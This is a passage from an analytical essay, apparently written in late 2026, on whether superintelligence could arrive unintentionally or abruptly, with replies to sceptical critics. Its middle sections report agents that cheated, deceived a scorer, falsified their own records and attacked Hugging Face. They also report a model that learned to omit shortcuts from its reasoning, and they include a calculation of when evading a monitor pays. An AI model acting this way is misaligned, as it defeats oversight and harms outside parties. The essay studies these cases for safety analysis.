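The second step is overstated. Developers can predict some results before testing. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from far smaller models, and average scores tend to follow trends. Particular abilities are much harder to predict, including those that seem to emerge suddenly once models reach a certain size.

Developers can also overlook an ability for a long time because nobody has thought to test for it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals than any other model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because no test for the ability existed yet. The ability matters for safety because a model that has it could hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it.

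Having the tests doesn't always settle the question either. Google's safety report on its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, runs to 217 pages, yet in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching several thresholds. At one it could give attackers significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, and at another it could evade human oversight. Mowshowitz adds that the model is much more likely than earlier ones to recognise when it is being tested, and that the effect on the results is unclear.

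Google added safeguards anyway. A company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can still act as if it had, so this doubt is quite different from crossing it without realizing.

A developer can miss some of a model's abilities and still know its general level. To overlook superintelligence, the developer would have to miss nearly all of them at once. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has 20 important abilities, and the developer's tests have a one-in-five chance of missing each. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is about 99%, but the chance of missing all 20 is about one in a hundred trillion.

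The misses might not be independent, though. If a model did badly on purpose whenever it recognised a test, or if testers always gave it too little time, all its scores would be too low. General measures are also imprecise for the best models. Lee's range for a single model's time horizon, for example, covers more than a year of progress at the pace of 2026. A developer could therefore misjudge a model's general level by several months of progress, which would matter a great deal only if superintelligence were close.

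"Before anyone knows" also leaves unclear who doesn't know. *On Google's Safety Plan* observes that a new release can look like a big jump to users when its developers saw continuous progress. A superintelligence that the laboratory had been watching for months could still astonish the public, but its arrival would not be unintended.

### Runs, planners and automated research

The simplest way to build superintelligence unintentionally would be a training run that goes much better than expected. The results of large runs do surprise companies, and sometimes disappoint them. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, planned to release it in June and then reportedly dropped it, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. An analyst quoted in the article estimated that training a comparable model costs up to $400 million. Google would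 presumably not have announced the model if it had known how it would turn out.

To produce superintelligence from the level of late 2026, a training run would have to beat expectations by a very wide margin. A model a full year ahead of the trend in time horizons would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, compared with 27 hours for the best public models. That would be extraordinary and might automate a good deal of AI research, but it would not be superintelligence. A model three years ahead would manage tasks of about 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen working years, and might count as superintelligent. Professional forecasters were wrong by about three years on school mathematics in 2022, but three years of progress amounted to far less then.

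Training might also produce a planner that nobody asked for. Training is in effect a search through possible settings of the weights, and it keeps whatever scores well. Every successful chess program protects its queen, because this helps it win. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind trained to succeed is "being trained to want". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts nearly everything they predict, but in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) he accepts that optimisation can produce unexpected abilities, at least "within a prescribed space of possibilities".

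A common objection is that designed tools lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. The Persuasion essay lists among its opponents' false assumptions the idea that AI systems will "grow their own goals" independently of human direction. Natural selection favoured ancestors that ate, competed and reproduced, and no comparable process has acted on a coding assistant. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would spontaneously desire power. But an AI that plans could seek power without desiring it, if it tended to do whatever earned high scores in training. The objection also concerns what a superintelligence would want, and one that wanted nothing could still be built unintentionally.

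Companies now sell agents, AI systems that plan and act over many steps, so developers are deliberately trying to build planners. This weakens the argument for an unintentional route more than the objection does.

Superintelligence could also arise unintentionally through automated research, if overseers set an AI to improve some system and it went much further than they intended. Klainerman describes two early examples of automated research. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at rewriting itself. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman stresses that people set the objectives and the tests in both cases.

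How far automated research could get ahead of its overseers depends on how fast it goes and how often they check. At the pace of 2026, an overseer who checks once a week will find time horizons about 5% longer each time. If automated research cut the doubling time to one week, an overseer who didn't check for four weeks would miss a sixteenfold gain. This route therefore depends on much of the self-improvement argument being true, and it is the only route in which speed itself makes an accident more likely.

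### The attack on Hugging Face

A large group of agents might also do together what none of them could do alone, even if nobody designed them to cooperate. Something like this happened in July 2026. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them set up and used a message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

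The incident began when OpenAI unintentionally gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents started looking for ways to cheat. They soon had a method for producing the answer to any task. But they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they set out to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, although they wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

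The group achieved several things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. This is the most important finding for the argument that superintelligence could be built unintentionally, because a developer who tests agents one at a time will underestimate what a thousand of them can do by cooperating.

It was also hard to find out what had happened. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things about the incident that even an investigator had got badly wrong beforehand, including its scale and what the agents were after. The investigators discovered only on their second-to-last day that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, all small. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports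 that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, so they could not say whether later attempts went further.

Still, nobody had built a superintelligence without noticing. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. They did not always coordinate well, and by July 13 they had found no way to alter their earlier records. Even if the group became much more capable, it might not qualify as a superintelligence, because seven hundred agents assigning one another work look more like a company than a mind, and Bostrom's definition excludes companies.

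Cotra's personal view is more alarming. To Cotra, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. Cotra expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and might use it to influence the development of later models. If so, automated research could continue in a direction that no overseer had chosen. But Cotra is extrapolating from two data points, and the jump between them depended a lot on circumstances that OpenAI can change, such as the impossible tasks.

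Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, emphasize those circumstances. As quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they see "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI and no sign of an "emerging superintelligence". They think people misread the incident because systems that talk like us seem to have minds like ours. Much of the record supports them. OpenAI set impossible tasks, failed to separate the agents and left them a way to reach other companies' computers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also treats the failure of existing safeguards as something to explain.

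But bad security explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them organised an attack. It also doesn't rebut the argument that superintelligence could arrive unintentionally, which relies on careful companies making mistakes of this kind. Riemer and Peter are right that the attack isn't evidence of superintelligence, but it is evidence about how closely a leading developer was watching.

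Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, looks for the cause in training. Agents earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Let R be the reward and P the penalty. Let q be the chance of success when the agent obeys the rules, s the chance when it breaks them, and m the chance that the monitor catches a violation. Breaking the rules then earns more on average if

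(s − q)R > mP

Suppose the penalty is five times the reward and cheating succeeds half the time. On a task that an honest agent completes 45% of the time, cheating is the better strategy only if the monitor catches fewer than 1% of violations. On an impossible task, where q is zero, it is the better strategy if the monitor catches fewer than 10%. Baum adds that further training can make agents better at evading the monitor, which lowers m and makes cheating the better strategy more often. This analysis of incentives can't prove what caused the attack, but it fits the fact that the trouble started with agents whose tasks were impossible.

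Developers have since reduced the problem. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test by the security startup Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's two newest models 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated at least 10% of the time. Even at 0.8%, ten thousand agents with one opportunity each would cheat about 80 times. The test is also limited to 25 scenarios that its designers thought of in advance, and hardly anyone had expected separate agents to find one another and cooperate.

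### A penalty applied by mistake

The other case from 2026 is much smaller. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning by mistake. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

Google's figures, which Cheng quotes, suggest that it learned to do so. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

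If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number mentioned in the model's written reasoning fell by about a tenth, while the number left out roughly quadrupled. Anyone relying on that reasoning would then have thought the model's behaviour was improving when it was getting worse.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same kind of error at Anthropic as at Google ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). Redwood warns that such errors can hide misbehaviour, and that later models might inherit the problem if developers use the affected models to start their training.

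These are good examples of human error, and they support the third step of the argument because the error damaged the tool developers use to look for trouble. They don't show a model becoming more capable than anyone realised. Google's run was small and contributed to no product. An error of this kind does more to hide a model's intentions than its abilities, because a score in mathematics or programming doesn't depend on what the model's written reasoning reveals. The exception is a model that does badly on purpose, since its written reasoning might be the best evidence of that, and an error like this in training could remove it.

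### The objection from deliberate investment

On one view, superintelligence is very unlikely to be built by accident, because frontier AI takes enormous sums of money, scarce chips and large teams of engineers. A company that spends $400 million on a training run does so deliberately, and several of the companies that can afford one have said they want to build superintelligence.

This is close to decisive against one kind of accident. At present costs, a firm that only wants a better shopping assistant won't reach superintelligence before the laboratories that are spending billions on it. Falling costs make little difference. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability halved every year, a $400 million training run would cost about $400,000 ten years later, and many firms could afford it. But the leading laboratories would have deliberately passed that level long before. A small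 firm would get to superintelligence first only if it turned out to depend on a cheap idea that the large laboratories had missed.

The objection is much weaker against the possibility that developers would fail to foresee or notice what they were building. Drug companies also deliberately spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single product, and still discover some of its effects only after many people have taken it. OpenAI says the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had paid for the model and set up the experiment, but that did not enable it to predict what the agents would do.

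Large investments make it more likely that somebody will notice if a superintelligence is being built unintentionally. A company that has spent so much has a strong reason to test the result, and there are few enough of these companies that governments could watch them all. But a company also has reason to stop testing once it knows a product will sell, and commercial tests may not cover the abilities that matter most for safety.

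### Klainerman's comparison with synthetic life

Klainerman doubts that people could build a self-improving superintelligence even deliberately, and considers it a more ambitious goal than making self-replicating life out of ordinary chemicals, which scientists have been trying to do for seventy years. They have made many of the parts. In 2010 researchers put a chemically synthesised genome in control of a bacterial cell, though they relied on the existing cell's machinery. In 2026 others combined the copying of DNA with the production of membrane lipids. But nobody has got all the parts to sustain one another. The biochemist Anthony Futerman has pointed out that reactions that work in isolation can fail when other compounds are present.

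Klainerman sees the same gap in AI. Researchers can improve particular components under human direction, but that is radically different from a process that keeps improving itself without researchers. If they can't build such a process deliberately, it seems far-fetched that they would build one by accident.

The comparison is a useful warning that having the components of a self-improving system is not the same as having the system. It is weaker as an argument that such a system couldn't arise by accident, because on the standard scientific account life began without anyone intending it. Life took a whole planet and a very long time to begin, so its origin gives no reason to expect a self-improving system to appear by accident in a laboratory next year. But it does mean that failure to make something on purpose is weak evidence that it can't arise unplanned.

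The two fields also differ in how much researchers gain from partial success. A cell with only most of its parts is dead, and chemists have no simple measure of how close they came to a living one. AI developers have test scores that rise in small steps, and their unfinished systems are already useful, including for building the next ones.

Klainerman's comparison is about autonomy, so it counts mainly against automated research that continues without people. It has little bearing on a training run that people design and pay for but underestimate.

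In an earlier essay, *AI and the doomsday scenario* (2026), Klainerman asks how people who have no idea of their own design could design better versions of themselves. The natural answer is that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, since training can succeed without anyone understanding the result. Klainerman half concedes this by observing that the people who wrote the chess program Stockfish may be terrible at chess. But chess is a single narrow task, and the two sides disagree about whether the same can happen for intelligence in general. Klainerman's request that proponents supply a mechanism is fair.

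### Aiming at a goal and noticing that one has reached it

A laboratory could set out to build superintelligence and still not know when it had succeeded. In an interview quoted by The Week, Bostrom compared entering the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, sees no change at that moment. Klainerman draws the same implication from Vinge's original use of the image, that nobody could tell when a superintelligence had come into existence, but rejects the analogy on other grounds.

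The event horizon analogy supports this argument less than it seems to. A traveller can't feel an event horizon, but an astronomer who knows the black hole's mass can calculate where it is. For AI, trends in general ability are a rough substitute for that calculation. A laboratory can't get a date from them, but it should be able to tell from them when it needs to look carefully.

Laboratories also have not agreed on what they are looking for. Altman and Elon Musk both said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and the scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, replied that none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant. Superintelligence has a definition, but applying it means deciding how many tasks count as "virtually all" and who the best humans are at each. A laboratory would then have to run the tests, rule out errors and settle internal arguments about the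 results. If that took three months at the pace of 2026, time horizons would grow by almost 80% in the meantime. A company looking for superintelligence would probably not miss it for years, but it could easily take weeks or months to recognize it.

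## The objection that the scenario is speculation

In the summer of 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of a singularity as speculative and "made up", The Week reported. Many critics agree, but for different reasons. Some object that nobody has ever observed an intelligence explosion. Others say that its proponents argue from stories, imagine unlimited powers, leave their main terms undefined or rely on too many uncertain steps. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others. Most of the objections also apply to people who are sure that nothing abrupt will happen.

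### No evidence

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and argues that no evidence supports any of them:

1. AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate.
2. Developers will give it a general-purpose intelligence like ours.
3. Silicon can support human intelligence.
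4. Intelligence can grow without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

The evidence on exponential growth has changed most since then. Kelly found that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, and none of the experts he asked could point to an output that was. Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, are now growing exponentially. Kelly could still object that they don't measure intelligence itself, but he could no longer write that there is "zero evidence". The assumption about generality has gained support too. Kelly expected hundreds of specialised systems because he thought a machine that does everything tends to do nothing very well. General-purpose language models now write most of the code at several leading laboratories.

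Superintelligence doesn't depend on the other assumptions, at least as Kelly states them. It would not have to think as people do, so whether silicon can reproduce human thought matters little. Its intelligence would have to be well above ours, but not infinite. Kelly reasonably asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit of intelligence. Chess and Go programs show that we aren't at the limit in those games, but they are far from showing this for everything.

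Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and cells would still take days or years to respond to an experiment. The need for experiments limits what a superintelligence could achieve in its first weeks. It slows the arrival of superintelligence only to the extent that AI research itself depends on slow or scarce experiments, and nobody has yet settled how much it does.

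El Louadi (2025) makes a recent version of this objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He writes that, sixty years after Good, there have been "exactly zero instances" of sustained, autonomous self-improvement. He adds that people devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025, that progress did not suddenly accelerate, and that gains shrank as budgets grew.

A year later, there was still no system that kept improving itself without people. But El Louadi also lists recursive self-improvement in general as unobserved, and METR's findings at Anthropic have made that claim out of date. Bostrom, quoted in The Week, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks today's systems still cannot keep learning. He compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

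El Louadi's two graphs were weak evidence even in 2025. One plots an "observed" line for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and the line shows no break. But he calculated it instead of measuring it. He took the growth in computing power, C, and applied a known scaling law under which loss falls as a fixed power of C:

loss = a × C^(−α)

If C grows exponentially, the logarithm of the loss must fall in a straight line, so the graph would look the same whether or not AI had begun to speed up its own development.

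The other graph compares annual research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%. A model that gained 16 points a year would go from 40% to full marks in under four years, and its score couldn't rise after that even if the model kept improving. A rise from 90% to 93.6% looks small, but it removes over a third of the remaining mistakes. AI research may well have diminishing returns, but smaller gains on a test with a maximum score can't establish that.

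The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are better evidence, and El Louadi is right that they should make people more sceptical. How much more depends on what they expected. Suppose someone in 1965 gave an intelligence explosion a 50% chance of ever happening, spread evenly over the next 200 years. Sixty years without one should lower that to 41%. If they had spread the same 50% over 80 years, it should fall to 20%. People who set dates that have passed, such as Henry Adams, made predictions that failed. Good's claim was about what happens once a machine can surpass people at designing machines, and no such machine has existed, so his claim has not been tested.

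Some proponents reply that they don't need observations. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay that makes a similar complaint, wrote that if a future system logically implies certain risks, it is silly to answer that there is no empirical evidence. This is only partly right, because logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises need their own support. The argument from self-improvement assumes that returns to research stay high enough, and whether they do is a matter of measurement.

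Researchers have measured them roughly, and the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. There is therefore some evidence for an explosion, but not enough to be confident that one would happen. The estimates don't justify confidence that the feedback loop will fade, either.

### Stories and analogies

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize. They searched Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for evidence and found mostly fiction. One of its three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. The chapter on why AI would acquire alien goals has a dialogue of about 800 words between two extraterrestrials and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink. Barnett and colleagues found almost no research on real systems there, and they compare the method to theology. (They also call the theory unfalsifiable, which is a separate charge.)

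Their description of the chapter seems fair, but the chapter is about what a superintelligence would want. Arguments about how fast one would arrive rely on other analogies, mainly Fermi's reactor and the evolution of humans from apes. This raises the question of when an analogy is evidence and when it is only an illustration.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains the philosopher Mary Hesse's way of judging analogies. *Horizontal* relations are similarities between the two things compared, and *vertical* relations are connections within each thing, such as one feature causing another. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. These are horizontal relations, and there are plenty of them, but Reid had little reason to think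 that any of those features produces life. At the other extreme, engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through pipes, because the same equations govern both. Most analogies fall in between. Charles Darwin thought that the work of animal breeders made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that was enough reason to test it against other facts.

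Yudkowsky and Soares's dragon analogy fails this test completely. To argue that slow progress wouldn't help, they imagine people trying to enslave young dragons, which will turn on their owners once they mature, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slower childhood would make them safer. The analogy has no vertical relations to carry over, so it can only illustrate the view, not give readers a reason to hold it.

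The analogy with Fermi's reactor is much stronger. Physicists know exactly why a pile with a multiplication factor above 1 behaves so differently from one below it. It is doubtful whether AI resembles a reactor in this respect, since it might have no such factor. Cunningham and colleagues' model of the feedback loop includes one, but then the argument depends on the model's equations, and the reactor only illustrates it.

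The analogy between evolution and training, from which Yudkowsky and Soares drew their ice-cream example, is the hardest to judge. Barnett and colleagues dispute the vertical relation because evolution can act only on the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every number in the network directly. Training may therefore lack the feature that made evolution's results so hard to predict. They prefer to compare training with upbringing, which can have predictable results. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

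This is a good objection, but it replaces one analogy with another, and we can only choose between them by observing how trained systems behave. Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares would point out that nobody at OpenAI wanted it. But the agents were trying to get high scores, which training rewards, so their behaviour was not very alien. Barnett and colleagues had also already named reward gaming as one of the more plausible risks.

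Critics also use animal analogies. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski observed that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, and that the Australian army lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. He concluded that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee control. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out that people, unlike cats, can be persuaded, hired or blackmailed by text alone. It adds that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side, as when people went from fighting rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. Cats and emus are real, unlike dragons, but they are not much better as evidence about AI.

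### Powers without limits

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thinks that much of the fear of AI treats it as magic. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it glow, play music and display his own *Principia*, but he would have no idea how it did these things or what it couldn't do. He might not guess that it needs charging, and he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks argues that we are in the same position with any technology far enough beyond our own. When he doubts some power of a future AI, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He replies that this is not an argument and that "nothing in the universe is without limit."

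Cegłowski similarly questions the motives of believers in superintelligence. He thinks that imagining building something with all the attributes of God lets committed atheists enjoy the comforts of faith.

MIRI has answered this charge more than once. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, its reply to the critic Ernest Davis, notes that Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or make anything omnipotent. It adds that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited in important ways. Yudkowsky used the same comparison in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower, and Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human as seen by a chimpanzee. He added that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517.

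These replies show that a finite advantage can be overwhelming, but they don't answer Brooks's objection, which is about how we could know which predicted powers are possible. Someone in 1517 who predicted "magic" for 2017 would have been right in a way, but couldn't have known that people would have aeroplanes and still be unable to transmute lead in a kitchen. To answer the objection, a proponent has to name limits on what a superintelligence could do. MIRI does so at least once, conceding that all the computing power in the universe couldn't crack a 2,048-bit encryption key by brute force.

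The objection is weaker against claims about how superintelligence would arrive than against claims about what it could do afterwards. The models of self-improvement begin with AI that is about as good as a human researcher, so they don't assume magical abilities at the start. They begin to treat intelligence as magic when somebody raises a practical obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, and the only answer is that a sufficiently clever system would find a way around it. A better answer would explain how the system could do this and how much computing power it would save.

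Brooks then confidently forecasts that less intelligent and less hostile machines will exist long before malevolent superintelligences, and that some merely grumpy or annoying ones will come before those. Challenges may come, he writes, but "they will not be sudden and unexpected". This is also Christiano's argument, and it may be correct. But in the same essay Brooks holds that the properties of artificial general intelligence are "completely unknown". If so, nobody knows whether it will arrive gradually. He also calls the success of deep learning an isolated event and allows that other such events could suddenly produce a rapid step in the performance of many AI systems.

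His warning about trends also applies to both sides of the argument. An iPod costing up to $400 held 10 gigabytes of music in 2002 and 160 in 2007. At that rate, it should have held about 160,000 by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had only 256. Exponential growth can stop abruptly, so nobody should assume that AI's will continue. For the same reason, a long record of steady progress doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

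### Undefined terms

Having complained that the executives who announced the singularity never defined it, Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, tried out some definitions himself. If the singularity means technology that has escaped human control, people can still switch AI off. If it means humans merging with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil has it, that is clearly some way off. If it means Good's machine that surpasses everyone at everything, Marcus has a list of ten tasks that such a machine should manage, and he counted at most two that AI could do. (The count is his own, and it predates the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September.)

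So the complaint is justified, but Marcus also shows how to deal with it. Once someone picks a definition, Altman's announcement can be checked, and by these definitions it was false. Another critic of Altman, in an article for the University of Sydney, goes further and argues that the term has had a precise meaning since Vinge's 1993 paper: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, setting off an acceleration too fast for people to predict or control. That definition is less precise than the critic claims, because it doesn't specify which tasks count or how fast is too fast.

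Kelly goes further and argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can beat any person at any physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

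Defining superintelligence by tasks avoids the ranking problem, since a system that met the definition would be smarter on any reasonable scale. The industrial comparison is harder to dismiss, but it applies less to software. Machines are specialised partly because a vehicle can't easily be both a crane and a racing car. A language model that is bad at arithmetic or chess can use a calculator or a chess program without becoming worse at anything else.

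Vague words do the most harm when their meaning changes halfway through an argument. Cegłowski suspects this of "general intelligence", which can mean skill with language, skill at designing AI or the ability to understand people. MIRI answers that a term can be vague without being equivocal, and that the main arguments can be restated without the phrase, which is true of many of them. But *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the libertarian magazine Reason, gives a plausible example of a loaded definition. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. If steering is part of the definition, every sufficiently intelligent system counts as a world-shaping agent without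 further argument. Treating the growth equation's rise in software efficiency as a rise in intelligence is a similar mistake.

Sceptics also need to define their terms. Marcus expects no singularity this decade, but has just shown that the word has at least four meanings. Anyone who forecasts that nothing abrupt will happen has to say which of the three senses of "abrupt" they mean, because the forecast could be right in one sense and wrong in another.

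### A chain of uncertain steps

In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that every story of AI doom depends on one event that nobody has explained. He says a huge and sudden development would have to make self-improvement possible, lead to superintelligence, give the system intentions of its own and make it want to destroy humanity. He thinks each part is speculative at best, and finds it "truly wild" that public debate treats the whole scenario as inevitable.

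Only self-improvement and superintelligence concern arrival. Intentions and hostility concern what happens next, so doubts about them don't make an abrupt arrival less likely. The arrival itself still needs several steps, however. One version of the argument from self-improvement requires that:

1. AI comes to do all of AI research.
2. The returns to that research stay high enough for progress to speed up.
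3. A shortage of computing power doesn't stop it.
4. Each round of improvement can become short.
5. All this research finds a way to superintelligence.

Suppose each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening and the steps are independent. The chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so someone who finds every step likely should then find the conclusion unlikely. The 70% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

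| Chance of each step | Two steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |

Yudkowsky thinks that this kind of calculation usually misleads, because one can split almost any event into stages until it looks improbable. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. After Trump had passed four, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won, which proves little by itself because unlikely things sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky is right that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier stages have already been passed.

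Dependence between the steps can change the answer a great deal. An AI able to do all of AI research would presumably also be good at choosing experiments, so a shortage of computing power would be less of an obstacle. If the first step has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance given those before it, the total is 46% instead of 17%, though it can never exceed the first step's 70%. Dependence can also lower the total. If AI became able to do all the research mainly because developers built much larger computers, that would suggest that software research yields less than it seems to.

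A list may also include unnecessary steps. A sudden, enormous increase in the number of AI researchers could produce a very fast burst of progress even if the returns were too low to sustain it, so a short takeoff doesn't require the second step. If the remaining four steps are independent and each has a 70% probability, the probability that all four hold is 24%.

Proponents add that superintelligence might also arrive abruptly without any self-improvement, through a jump at some threshold. If two independent routes each have a 17% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.83², or 31%.

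This reply can mislead in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true chance of 2%, and someone estimates each at 8%. The true chance that at least one works is 18%, but the estimates imply 57%, and adding them up gives 80%. Routes also tend to share steps. If every route requires AI to become a capable researcher, and the chance of that is 50%, the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 50%, however many routes there are.

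Confidently denying that superintelligence would arrive abruptly also depends on several claims being true, because every route to an abrupt arrival has to fail. To be 95% sure that two independent routes both fail, one has to be about 97.5% sure that each does. None of the measurements of returns or of compute bottlenecks justifies that much certainty.

AI has already begun to speed up AI research without the single unexplained event that deBoer describes. Whether this will lead to superintelligence is still unexplained, and most of deBoer's objection still applies to that step.

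### Speculative, false and not worth acting on

All five complaints are about how well people have supported the claim, and none shows that it is false. A badly argued prediction can still come true. MIRI's example is the Wright brothers. Anyone who bet against them because many others had wrongly believed they could fly, without looking at the engineering, would have lost. The example should also worry proponents, because most of the people who believed they could fly were wrong.

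Kelly thinks a superhuman AI takeover is very improbable but not impossible, and compares it to an asteroid strike. He favours supporting the B612 Foundation, which works on protecting the Earth from asteroids, but he wouldn't let asteroids govern city planning. He accepts that an unlikely danger can deserve some effort, and disagrees with people who worry more about how much it deserves. El Louadi would give it less effort, because he thinks talk of superintelligence distracts governments from job losses and the power of a few large companies. MIRI expects attention to one danger of AI to draw attention to the others. Neither El Louadi nor MIRI offers much evidence about how attention to one danger affects attention to the rest.

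Cegłowski opened his talk with an example that separates all three ideas. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, and a self-sustaining reaction could have burned the air everywhere. The idea was speculative, since nobody had seen anything like it, and it turned out to be false. But Cegłowski calls it a legitimate concern, and physicists at Los Alamos were surely right to do the calculation before the test. They could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody knows such laws for intelligence, so calculations about an intelligence explosion can't yet give the same assurance that one will or won't happen.

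## Whether the claims can be tested

Nobody can calculate whether an intelligence explosion would happen, the way the physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. People have to watch how AI develops instead, and this helps only if those who hold rival views expect to see different things. Some critics think the case for an abrupt takeoff can't be tested this way, because its supporters could reconcile it with anything that happens beforehand.

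### What makes a claim testable

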